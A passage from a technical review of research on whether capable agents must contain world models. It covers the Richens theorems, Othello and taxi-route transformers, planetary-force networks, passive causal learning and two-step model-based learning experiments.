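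They tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and an arrow between them in a random direction. A program simulated the agents by calculating the better decision and choosing between the two at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in average utility between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The test shows that the procedure tolerates errors, but not that any trained agent performs well enough for it to work.

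The conclusion is partly contained in the premise, since an agent that responds well to every intervention must know something about what interventions do. It is less obvious that the agent's decisions together determine the relations between all the hidden variables that matter, because the agent reports only one decision at a time and good decisions depend only on average utility.

### Agents that reach goals in several steps

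In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) allow the agent's actions to change its environment, and they vary the goals rather than the conditions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other. Each action leads from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. In this paper, a world model is an estimate of these transition probabilities.

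A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine through a series of steps, or else find an engineer and report the fault. Two numbers describe how capable an agent is:

- The goal depth, n, is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. An agent with δ = 0.5 achieves every goal up to depth n at least half as often as the best possible agent would.

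If P is the true probability of some transition, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.14 if n = 51 and δ = 0.5, and at most 0.05 if n = 201 and δ = 0. An agent that fails often can still contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For example, with δ = 0.9, the error is also at most 0.05 if the depth n is 2,001.

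The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose that each time a robot pushes a stuck door, the door opens with probability 0.3 and then closes again. We give the robot a choice of two goals. It can press a green button or a red one, and then push the door ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot cannot influence how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chances by choosing the button for the more likely result.

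| k | Door opens at most k times (green) | Door opens more than k times (red) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 3, which tells an observer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be only about one percentage point wide. A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely result if it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4. Each push counts as two subgoals, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the button adds another. The goal therefore has a depth of 21 with ten pushes and 201 with 100.

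Such an agent can miss rare events. If a push has a 1% chance of breaking the door, the error bound for n = 201 and δ = 0.5 is about 1.4 percentage points, larger than the probability itself. The agent could meet the performance requirement while behaving as if the door never broke. As Richens and colleagues note, agents with limited goals or imperfect performance need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

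The proof requires competence at only about n goals for each transition, rather than at every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could help explain how training on some tasks produces abilities at others, because an agent that has learned the transition probabilities has, in principle, enough information to pursue any goal in the same environment.

### An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions

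Richens and colleagues tried to recover the model in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They asked each agent to choose between simpler goals, such as getting a certain result several times in a row or missing it several times in a row. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

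| Maximum goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals gave better estimates up to a depth of about 50. Beyond that, the errors hardly changed unless the agent had more experience, presumably because the procedure had already recovered most of what the agent had learned.

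All the agents violated the theorem's main assumption. No matter how much experience they had, they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average.

However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to calculate what to do. The recovery procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that a model can be recovered from a policy that was computed from one. It provides no evidence about whether an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning learns a model.

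### One-step goals and the good regulator theorem

The performance requirement has to include goals with several steps. Suppose a robot only has to choose which of two buttons is more likely to open a door at once. It will press the left button whether the left and right buttons work 90% and 20% of the time or 3% and 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that, even if an agent makes the best choice for every one-step goal like this, nobody can use its policy to narrow down any transition probability. Their proof uses a case where every action has the same effects, so all choices are equally good and any pattern of choices is compatible with any value of the probability. Such an agent may still need to know which action is better, but not by how much, so the theorem does not refute Brooks's claim for these agents.

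An older result shows why such a limit matters. People often cite R. C. Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues argue that its theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible always takes the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model of the system, but the rule may prescribe the same action in every state. A closed valve, for instance, keeps the flow through a pipe at zero whatever the pressure, yet contains no information about the pressure.

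The newer theorems avoid this problem because they recover the actual probabilities or causal graph, and a constant policy could not meet their performance requirements. They also differ from results in decision theory according to which an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it had certain beliefs and goals. One can ascribe such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, and they may be false. Richens and colleagues measure performance in the real environment, so the model they recover must be approximately true.

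### Why new environments require more than new goals

An agent that can pursue many goals in one environment may still fail to cope with changes to that environment. Suppose that turning a key has a 0.9 probability of turning on both an engine and a lamp, and otherwise leaves both off. The engine may power the lamp, or current through the lamp may start the engine. If the agent's only relevant action is to turn the key, both arrangements give the same transition probabilities.

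These figures are enough to plan for any goal that involves the lamp and the engine. But if somebody removes the bulb, the agent needs to know which one causes the other. The engine will still start if it causes the lamp to light, but not if the lamp causes it to start. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals, because almost all transition probabilities are compatible with either causal direction between two things that change in the same step.

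The transition probabilities still contain some causal information, since they describe what happens when the agent acts. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, places this information at Pearl's level of intervention, provided that an agent's choice of action is equivalent to setting it from outside. The probabilities aren't enough to answer counterfactual questions, except in deterministic environments like the light switch discussed earlier.

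### Extensions to randomised agents and hidden states

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can always see the full state of the environment. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent with incomplete information must know. Several papers have since relaxed these assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as their failure rate is below one half. This method needs the limit because a robot that chose the green or red button by coin toss would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. The guarantee is also weaker than for agents that do not randomise. With 100 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.25, the error is at most about 0.09, compared with 0.06.

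Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original choice between at most k and more than k openings covers every possible order of results, or 1,024 sequences for ten pushes and more than 10^30 for 100. In the simpler version, the robot chooses between two sequences, as in the 20-state experiment. It can press green to try for the door opening once, which has probability 0.3, or press red to try for the door staying shut several times in a row. The chance of three failures in a row is 34%, and of four, 24%. A perfect robot therefore chooses red for three failures and green for four, which places the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32. For an agent that does not randomise and has a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original bound.

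The theorem holds even if the agent cannot see the state at all, because the goals have no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as necessary, so its only real decision is which button to press at the start. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and that the theorem might be false if slower success counted for less. The theorem also fails for goals stated in terms of what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, for example, the agent can do perfectly well at such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

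When the agent can see everything, moving at random would achieve the original theorem's key goals just as well. The proof therefore depends on the agent's ability to judge which of two events is more likely, not on its skill at navigating or using tools. It is less surprising that such an agent must have information about probabilities.

Nayebi makes this explicit by treating each goal as a bet on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. Nayebi requires only low average regret, which is more realistic than a limit on the worst failure, and allows the agent to randomise. When the agent cannot see the full state, simple bets show only whether an event's probability is above or below 50%. To learn the probability, one can offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. With ten lotteries,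 at chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent's choices determine the probability with a typical error of at most 0.05.

Nayebi also derives a requirement for memory. Suppose a robot's key opens the door of one building 90% of the time and an identical-looking door of another building 10% of the time, and the robot must bet on whether the key will work. If it visits the buildings equally often but can't remember which one it is in, it wins half its bets, while a robot that remembers wins 90%. The forgetful robot's success rate is 44% below the best possible, so any robot that does better must remember something about the building. But an agent can have low regret without remembering distinctions that its tasks don't test. For example, a robot that never has to open a door doesn't need to remember which building it is in.

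In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, also argue for models that cover only part of the environment. They prove that agents able to carry out basic instructions across many tasks, such as picking up a red block, must have partial models that predict the results of those actions in situations where the actions can succeed. In simulated tabletop tasks, they used language models to rule out impossible actions and predict the results of the others. A search limited in this way considered fewer options and earned higher rewards than one that used a full model. But in a block-stacking test, mistakes about which actions were possible led to severe failures when the search budget was small, even though the program had a perfect simulator. These programs use their models explicitly, so the experiments show that partial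 models help with planning, but not that other agents acquire them.

### Information in a policy and a model in use

In a part of their discussion headed "No model-free path to general agents", Richens and colleagues argue that one of the main reasons for avoiding explicit models disappears because capable agents must learn a world model anyway. The heading is accurate if "model-free" describes an agent whose policy contains no information about how the environment works, but misleading if it refers to model-free reinforcement learning, which is a way of training. The theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough, however it was trained, so it cannot show that one kind of training will fail. If model-free reinforcement learning produced such an agent, the agent's policy would contain the model. Explicit models may still be quicker to learn or easier to inspect, but those claims need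 separate evidence.

Part of the difficulty is that, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. On the loosest reading, the claim that general agents contain world models means only that an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

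The robot at the stuck door could store a list of which button to press for each value of k from 0 to 10, with red for the first three values and green for the other eight. An observer could work out from the list that the door opens about 30% of the time, but the list does not contain this number and the robot never calculates it. The information is present in the policy, even though the robot chooses a button by looking up an entry rather than by using a model.

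Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove that the policy encodes a world model but do not claim that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside the agent, change what appears to be the model and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. They have done this with networks trained on board games, and have also looked for planning in agents trained by reward alone.

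The opposite mistake is also possible. An agent may have an accurate model but plan so badly with it that its performance is too poor for the theorem to apply. Its choices might then show less than it knows, and examining its internal activity could uncover a model that the questions did not reveal.

Extracting the model also takes many questions. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For goals with 100 attempts, halving the range each time finds each switching point in about seven questions, so the whole model takes roughly 14,000. This is easy with a simulated agent, but a robot in an ordinary house faces far more states than anyone could list. Richens and colleagues hope that better methods will let people extract models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe.

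The performance requirements are also hard to meet outside such small examples. A failure rate below 1 at every goal means the agent never fails completely at a goal the best agent could achieve. The requirement applies to the agent's first attempt, whereas an agent that may push the door 50 times before choosing a button can learn the probability on the spot. Richens and colleagues accept that such learning will be necessary where nobody can model the environment well in advance. Nayebi's results for average regret bring the theory closer to real agents, but they too apply only to the kinds of task on which someone has measured performance.

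### What follows for Pearl and Darwiche

Richens and Everitt's theorem supports Pearl's conclusion about "model-blind" machines if the term means machines that contain no causal model. An agent that does well under a sufficiently large set of shifts must have the information that an approximate causal model contains, so an agent without it will do badly under some of those shifts. The theorem doesn't support Pearl's conclusion if the term means only that nobody built a model in, because training could have put the information in the agent's policy.

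Training can produce a causal model only if the data and the learner's assumptions determine that model. In Richens and Everitt's example, a program learns to predict a label from an input that the label causes. Passive records of the two do not normally reveal which causes the other, so no training method that uses only such records can guarantee good predictions under every distribution shift unless it makes further assumptions. This limit is less strict for agents that act on their environment.

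Applied to Darwiche's distinction, the theorems weaken the link between the form of a representation and the information it contains. A policy is a function from situations and goals to actions, and one that works for enough goals contains the same information as a model of the environment. But Darwiche was concerned with how a system arrives at its answers, which the theorems do not address. They also do not show that the information is stored in parts that one can change separately, as Pearl's account of reasoning about actions requires. The 2024 theorem comes closest, because it covers agents that respond correctly when any one of the relevant variables changes. But only the agent's behaviour must have this flexibility, and a very large table of responses could provide it without separate parts.

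## Experiments on networks trained on data from a known world

Researchers can most easily check what a network has stored, and whether it uses that information, when they know exactly what produced the training data. They have therefore trained networks on small worlds with known rules, such as a board game, a street map or planets moving under gravity.

### Othello: reading the board and altering it

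In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The network received each game as a sequence of arbitrary symbols, drawn from a set of 60 with one for each square that players can move to, and was given no information about the board, colours or rules.

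After training, the network's most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because when the researchers removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences the network had never seen.

The network's internal activity at each of its eight layers is a list of 512 numbers computed from the game so far. Li and colleagues trained a small separate program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether each square was empty, black or white, and then tested it on new positions. A linear probe can only form weighted sums of the numbers, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. The table gives the share of squares each kind of probe got wrong at its best layer.

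| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the nonlinear probe might succeed by computing the board itself from traces of the moves, in which case the network would not contain the board. The poor results for the untrained network count against this. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of the remaining doubt by showing that a linear probe could read the board accurately when squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. The rules are the same for both players, so the network does not have to track who is black. Since "mine" means black on one move and white on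 the next, a weighted sum that picks out "mine" cannot also pick out "black".

Part of the board is easy to guess by recording who placed each disc and ignoring flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much the network adds to this guess. On the network that Li and colleagues released, a linear probe scored 0.99 out of 1, which closed 92% of the gap between this guess's score and a perfect score.

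Even an accurate probe establishes only an association between the network's activity and the board. The network might encode the board in its activity but not use that information to choose a move. Researchers have to intervene on the network to rule this out, much as they intervene on patients in a clinical trial.

Li and colleagues did this by picking a square and adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each legal move the network left out and each illegal move it included.

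In 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. In another 1,000 positions, which no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. These positions cannot have been in the training data, yet the network applied the rules to them correctly.

The two tests can disagree. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller networks on the same task. The smallest, with one layer, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the board from its activity. But altering the board represented in that activity did not change the network's moves to match, although it did in a four-layer network. A researcher who had used only a probe would have wrongly concluded that the one-layer network uses a model of the board.

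### What kind of model the Othello network has

*MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inside of networks now mostly use "world model" for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state. In reinforcement learning, the term means a predictor of how the state will change. The network's representation of the Othello board is a world model in the first sense. Because the board changes with every move, the network must also do something equivalent to applying the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the accepted account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

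The network may track the board with many local rules, each covering a few squares, and no general rule for flipping. Some researchers have described its calculations as a "bag of heuristics" for this reason. These rules can keep the board correct and still fall short of what Pearl wants from a model. A person can switch to a variant of Othello in which diagonal lines don't count by changing one rule, but someone editing the network might have to find and change hundreds of local rules.

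Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on 100 labelled examples. A network that represents a game by its board should then give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1, a transformer scored 0.70 whether or not it had first been trained on Othello. Four other types of network scored higher with Othello training than without it, but none scored above 0.69.

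The networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, their outputs often contained mistakes that left the legal moves unchanged. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a network often recovers only "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves.

This is compatible with a probe score of 0.99 because the two tests measure different things. A probe is trained on many positions whose boards the researchers supply, so it can learn to separate the board from the rest of the activity. A network given 100 arbitrary labels has to infer that they depend on the board and not, say, on the order of the moves, which a transformer can also look up. The Othello network can therefore represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it in a new task.

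### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes. For another, they imitated traffic by making small random changes to the street lengths before finding the shortest routes. A third learned from random routes.

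All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, a linear probe could read the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time, and at least 96% of their complete routes between new pairs of points were valid. The first network's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

But predicting legal next turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. An average rate of legal moves can also hide particular failures. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore test chess networks by searching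 for legal games that lead the network to predict an illegal move.

Vafa and colleagues designed two tests for the taxi networks that look further ahead. The first checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether, after routes that reach different places, the network recognises continuations that are possible from only one of them. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones that still left a way to reach the destination. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

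| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, they had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

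The networks trained on shortest routes resemble Pearl's traveller with a list of turns, who is lost as soon as the list no longer applies. The cause seems to be the training data. A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the first network had no examples of recovering from one, while random routes contain many wrong turns. The third network was also larger than the first and trained on more routes, 91 million against 2.9 million. But the second network, which was as large as the third and trained on 31 million routes, handled detours no better than the first.

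Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games after forced moves, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most of the positions a learner would need to see.

However, a detour is easier to handle than Pearl's roadblock, because the map stays the same and the network only has to work out where it is and continue from there. A roadblock removes a street from the map, so the traveller has to plan a route without it. None of these networks could be told that a street was closed, so the experiment does not test Pearl's claim directly. It does show that a network can cope with far more combinations of turns than it could have stored one by one, since 97% of the third network's routes were still valid when half its turns were random.

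### Better training and a second look at the map

Later work improved these results by changing the training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue that a transformer has little need to summarise where it is, because it can always look back at all the earlier turns. During training, they added a second, smaller network that predicts the transformer's next internal activity from its current activity and the next turn. The smaller network can only do this if the current activity contains what matters about the past, so the transformer learns to include that information. The smaller network is a world model in the reinforcement learning sense, although the states it predicts are the transformer's own learned representations.

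They used the random routes and trained for six passes through the data instead of one, because the networks were still improving after the first pass.

| Training method | Same place, same continuations | Valid routes with detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next turn | 0.65 | 85% |
| Predict several turns ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
| Predict the next turn and the next internal state | 0.71 | 95% |

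Longer training alone seems to have helped, since the corresponding figures in 2024 were 0.50 and 74%. The additional objective helped further, and the map drawn from that network's routes had only scattered, mostly local errors. But that network still gave different continuations for the same place in more than a quarter of cases, and predicting several turns ahead made the network equally robust to detours.

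*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) questions what the incoherent maps from 2024 showed. A map drawn from a network's routes will look wrong if the network's own map is wrong, but also if the network has a correct map and loses track of its position or chooses badly where to go next. The study found an accurate representation of the intersections and the streets between them inside a network trained on the taxi routes. Altering this representation changed the routes, which showed that the network uses it to navigate. The faults were in the parts that track the network's position on the map and guide it through the streets.

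This is the strongest evidence so far that the 2024 study underestimated what its networks had learned. It does not make the routes any better, but it matters for deciding what training can produce. A network that had learned only a list of turns would need to be replaced, while one that has a sound map but tracks its position poorly might need only different training, as Teoh and colleagues' results suggest.

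### Planets: the ellipse and the force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force that grows with the masses of the planet and the sun and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's applies to a falling apple or a spacecraft.

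Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked which account a network would find. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next position were almost perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999). They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. This should have been enough if the network had already been using something like Newton's law, but its forces for the other points were poor.

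For a larger test, they trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. On five samples of new systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them sensible. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and left out distance. When they instead used the answers of a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

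That comparison is less fair than it looks, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and in these simulations a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit. The mass can't be worked out from the positions, so even a network that had learned Newton's law perfectly would have failed, and a formula fitted to its guesses could look like nonsense. Two other results do not have this problem. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements around each other do reveal both masses, and the formula was still wrong. So the conclusion that this network did not generalise by Newton's law still holds, but these two results are better evidence for it than the five strange formulas.

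*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of the failure. The 2025 network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. It had to learn from the data that symbol 3,000 is next to symbol 3,001, and it learned this ordering only roughly. A linear probe recovered the positions from the network's representation of the symbols with an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The network therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate a force that depends on distance.

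Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks ordinary numbers as inputs and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The networks now predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they took as input. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and for the measurements of the ellipse.

| Positions available to the network | Force | Ellipse |
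|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network was given many past positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued it, but when it was given only two, it calculated the force. Its predictions were also more accurate with many positions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor Newton's account over Kepler's.

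The Newtonian result depends a good deal on the experiment's design. A planet's next position is roughly where it would arrive by continuing in a straight line through its last two positions, plus a correction proportional to the force. A network that predicts well from only these two positions must therefore compute something very close to the force. All the simulated suns also had the same mass, so the force depended on position alone. Liu and colleagues read the force from the networks' activity but did not alter that activity, so they used only the weaker of the two tests that Li and colleagues applied to Othello.

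The experiment still bears on Pearl and Bengio's exchange about how much of a "template" a learner needs. The template here was the assumption that the next position depends only on the last two, which includes nothing about gravity, masses or the square of the distance. This is far less than the expert knowledge Pearl usually has in mind, but the researchers did have to supply it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would also cope better with situations unlike its training data. For example, Newton's laws let one work out what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass by changing a single number, which can't be done from the ellipse alone.

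### Learning to experiment from recordings

The board, the map and the orbits each have one fixed set of rules. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the causal graph changes in every episode, so an agent has to discover it each time. Each episode has five variables, A to E. The agent can first set variables to high or low values and see how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and has to choose which variable to set.

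The agent learned only by imitation, predicting the actions of an expert program from recordings. The expert set each variable in turn, worked out the graph from the results and took the best action. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act for itself in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward.

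Simple rules of thumb, such as repeating whichever action produced the highest value of E, can also do fairly well at this task. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with those of two such rules and two strategies based on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any of these. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, the agent also learned to experiment on just the relevant five, including combinations it had never seen an expert test.

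This is consistent with the theorem that observation alone almost never determines what an action would do. The agent only watched during training, but the recordings show an expert setting variables from outside and the results, so they contain information at the level of intervention. Lampinen and colleagues write that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". They present this partly as a reply to Pearl's 2018 argument about systems that optimise a property of observed data, since their agent optimised one such property, the probability of the expert's actions.

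The agent also needed new interventions to learn about each new system. When the researchers let it only watch the variables instead of experimenting, it did much worse, as one would expect from the theorem. The agent had learned from the recordings how to find causes, but it still had to apply that method itself.

Verbal explanations can supply information that is missing from the events they describe. In another set of tasks, the agent had to pick the odd one out among several objects. During training, the right object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agent could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only shape, while others were trained on explanations about texture. When the researchers later made a different object stand out in each feature, the agents tended to choose by the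 feature their explanations had mentioned.

The researchers then described a similar task in words to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples of experiments. In these examples, the feature that mattered was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could then find out by experiment that the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary text is full of such explanations, from scientific articles to accounts of how somebody fixed a program.

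The systems in these experiments were small, with at most ten variables and no feedback loops. The agent had a separate input and action for every variable and never ran out of new recordings. It could also see the results on which the expert based its choices. If an expert acts on something the recordings leave out, an imitator may copy the action without the reason, and Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that imitation alone cannot generally solve this problem. They also did not look inside the agent for a causal graph, so the experiments show that it could find and use causes but not how it represented them. They expect that agents trained by acting would usually learn more robust strategies than agents that only watch.

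## Experiments with game players and agents, with and without planning

An agent that learns by acting can learn only which actions lead to reward, or it can also learn what each action does and use that knowledge to plan. Researchers have compared the two approaches in people, in artificial agents, and in programs that play Go, chess and puzzle games.

### A reward that moves

Suppose an agent repeatedly starts at a fork in a maze. The left corridor leads to a room with 8 points and the right corridor to a room with 3.

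After each step, Q-learning moves Q, its running estimate of the long-run reward from an action, part of the way towards what the agent has just found:

new Q = old Q + α · (reward + best Q in the next place − old Q)

Here α is a step size, say 1/2. After enough trips, Q is 8 for the left corridor and 3 for the right, so the agent goes left, although it has no record of where the left corridor leads.

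A model-based agent learns which room each corridor leads to and how many points each room holds. At the fork, it works out the total for each corridor and picks the corridor with the larger total.

A researcher now moves the 8 points to the right room, which then holds 11, and carries each agent directly into both rooms until it has learned what is there. On its next trip from the fork, the model-based agent compares 0 with 11 and goes right. The Q-learning agent has correct numbers for the rooms, but its numbers at the fork are still 8 and 3, because it updates an action only after taking it. It goes left, and Q for going left falls to 8 + ½ · (0 + 0 − 8) = 4. Since 4 is more than 3, it goes left again, and Q falls to 2. It goes right on the third trip.

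A replay buffer would shorten the delay, because the Q-learning agent could lower its value estimate for the left corridor by replaying remembered trips, without visiting it again.

The planner must calculate more before each choice to get this flexibility. But it often needs less experience because, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), a model of the world is often easier to learn than a full policy.

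### The two-step task

Psychologists use a similar idea to find out which kind of learning people rely on. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave 17 people about 200 rounds of a gambling task. In each round, a person first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two colours 70% of the time and to the other 30%. The person then chose between two options in that colour, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

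Rounds are informative when a symbol leads to its less usual colour. Suppose symbol A usually leads to green and symbol B to blue. Someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A ended in a reward. A planner reasons that blue led to a win and that B leads to blue more often. If the win raises the planner's estimate for blue by 10 percentage points, the estimate for A rises by 3 points and the estimate for B by 7.

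| Last round | Model-free learner's tendency to repeat the symbol | Planner's tendency to repeat the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Usual colour, win | Rises | Rises |
| Usual colour, no win | Falls | Falls |
| Unusual colour, win | Rises | Falls |
| Unusual colour, no win | Falls | Rises |

People showed both patterns. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two kinds of learning to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for model-free learning and 39% for planning. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both kinds of prediction, although many neuroscientists had assumed it reflected only the model-free kind. The planning signal there was stronger in people whose choices showed more planning.

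The task distinguishes planners from model-free learners, but *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planners do no better than model-free learners on this version of the task.

### A planner's choices from model-free training

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) gave a version of the task to recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next. At each step, the networks received what they currently saw and their previous action and reward. The researchers trained them with a model-free method over many episodes in which the chances of a reward kept changing. They then froze the networks' connections, so that training could no longer change them, and tested the networks on new episodes.

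The network still adapted to each episode, and its choices followed the planner's pattern. After a win in the unusual colour, it tended to switch. The network also estimated its future reward, which let the researchers calculate how far each result differed from its estimate. A model-based algorithm's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in these differences, and a model-free algorithm's for almost none.

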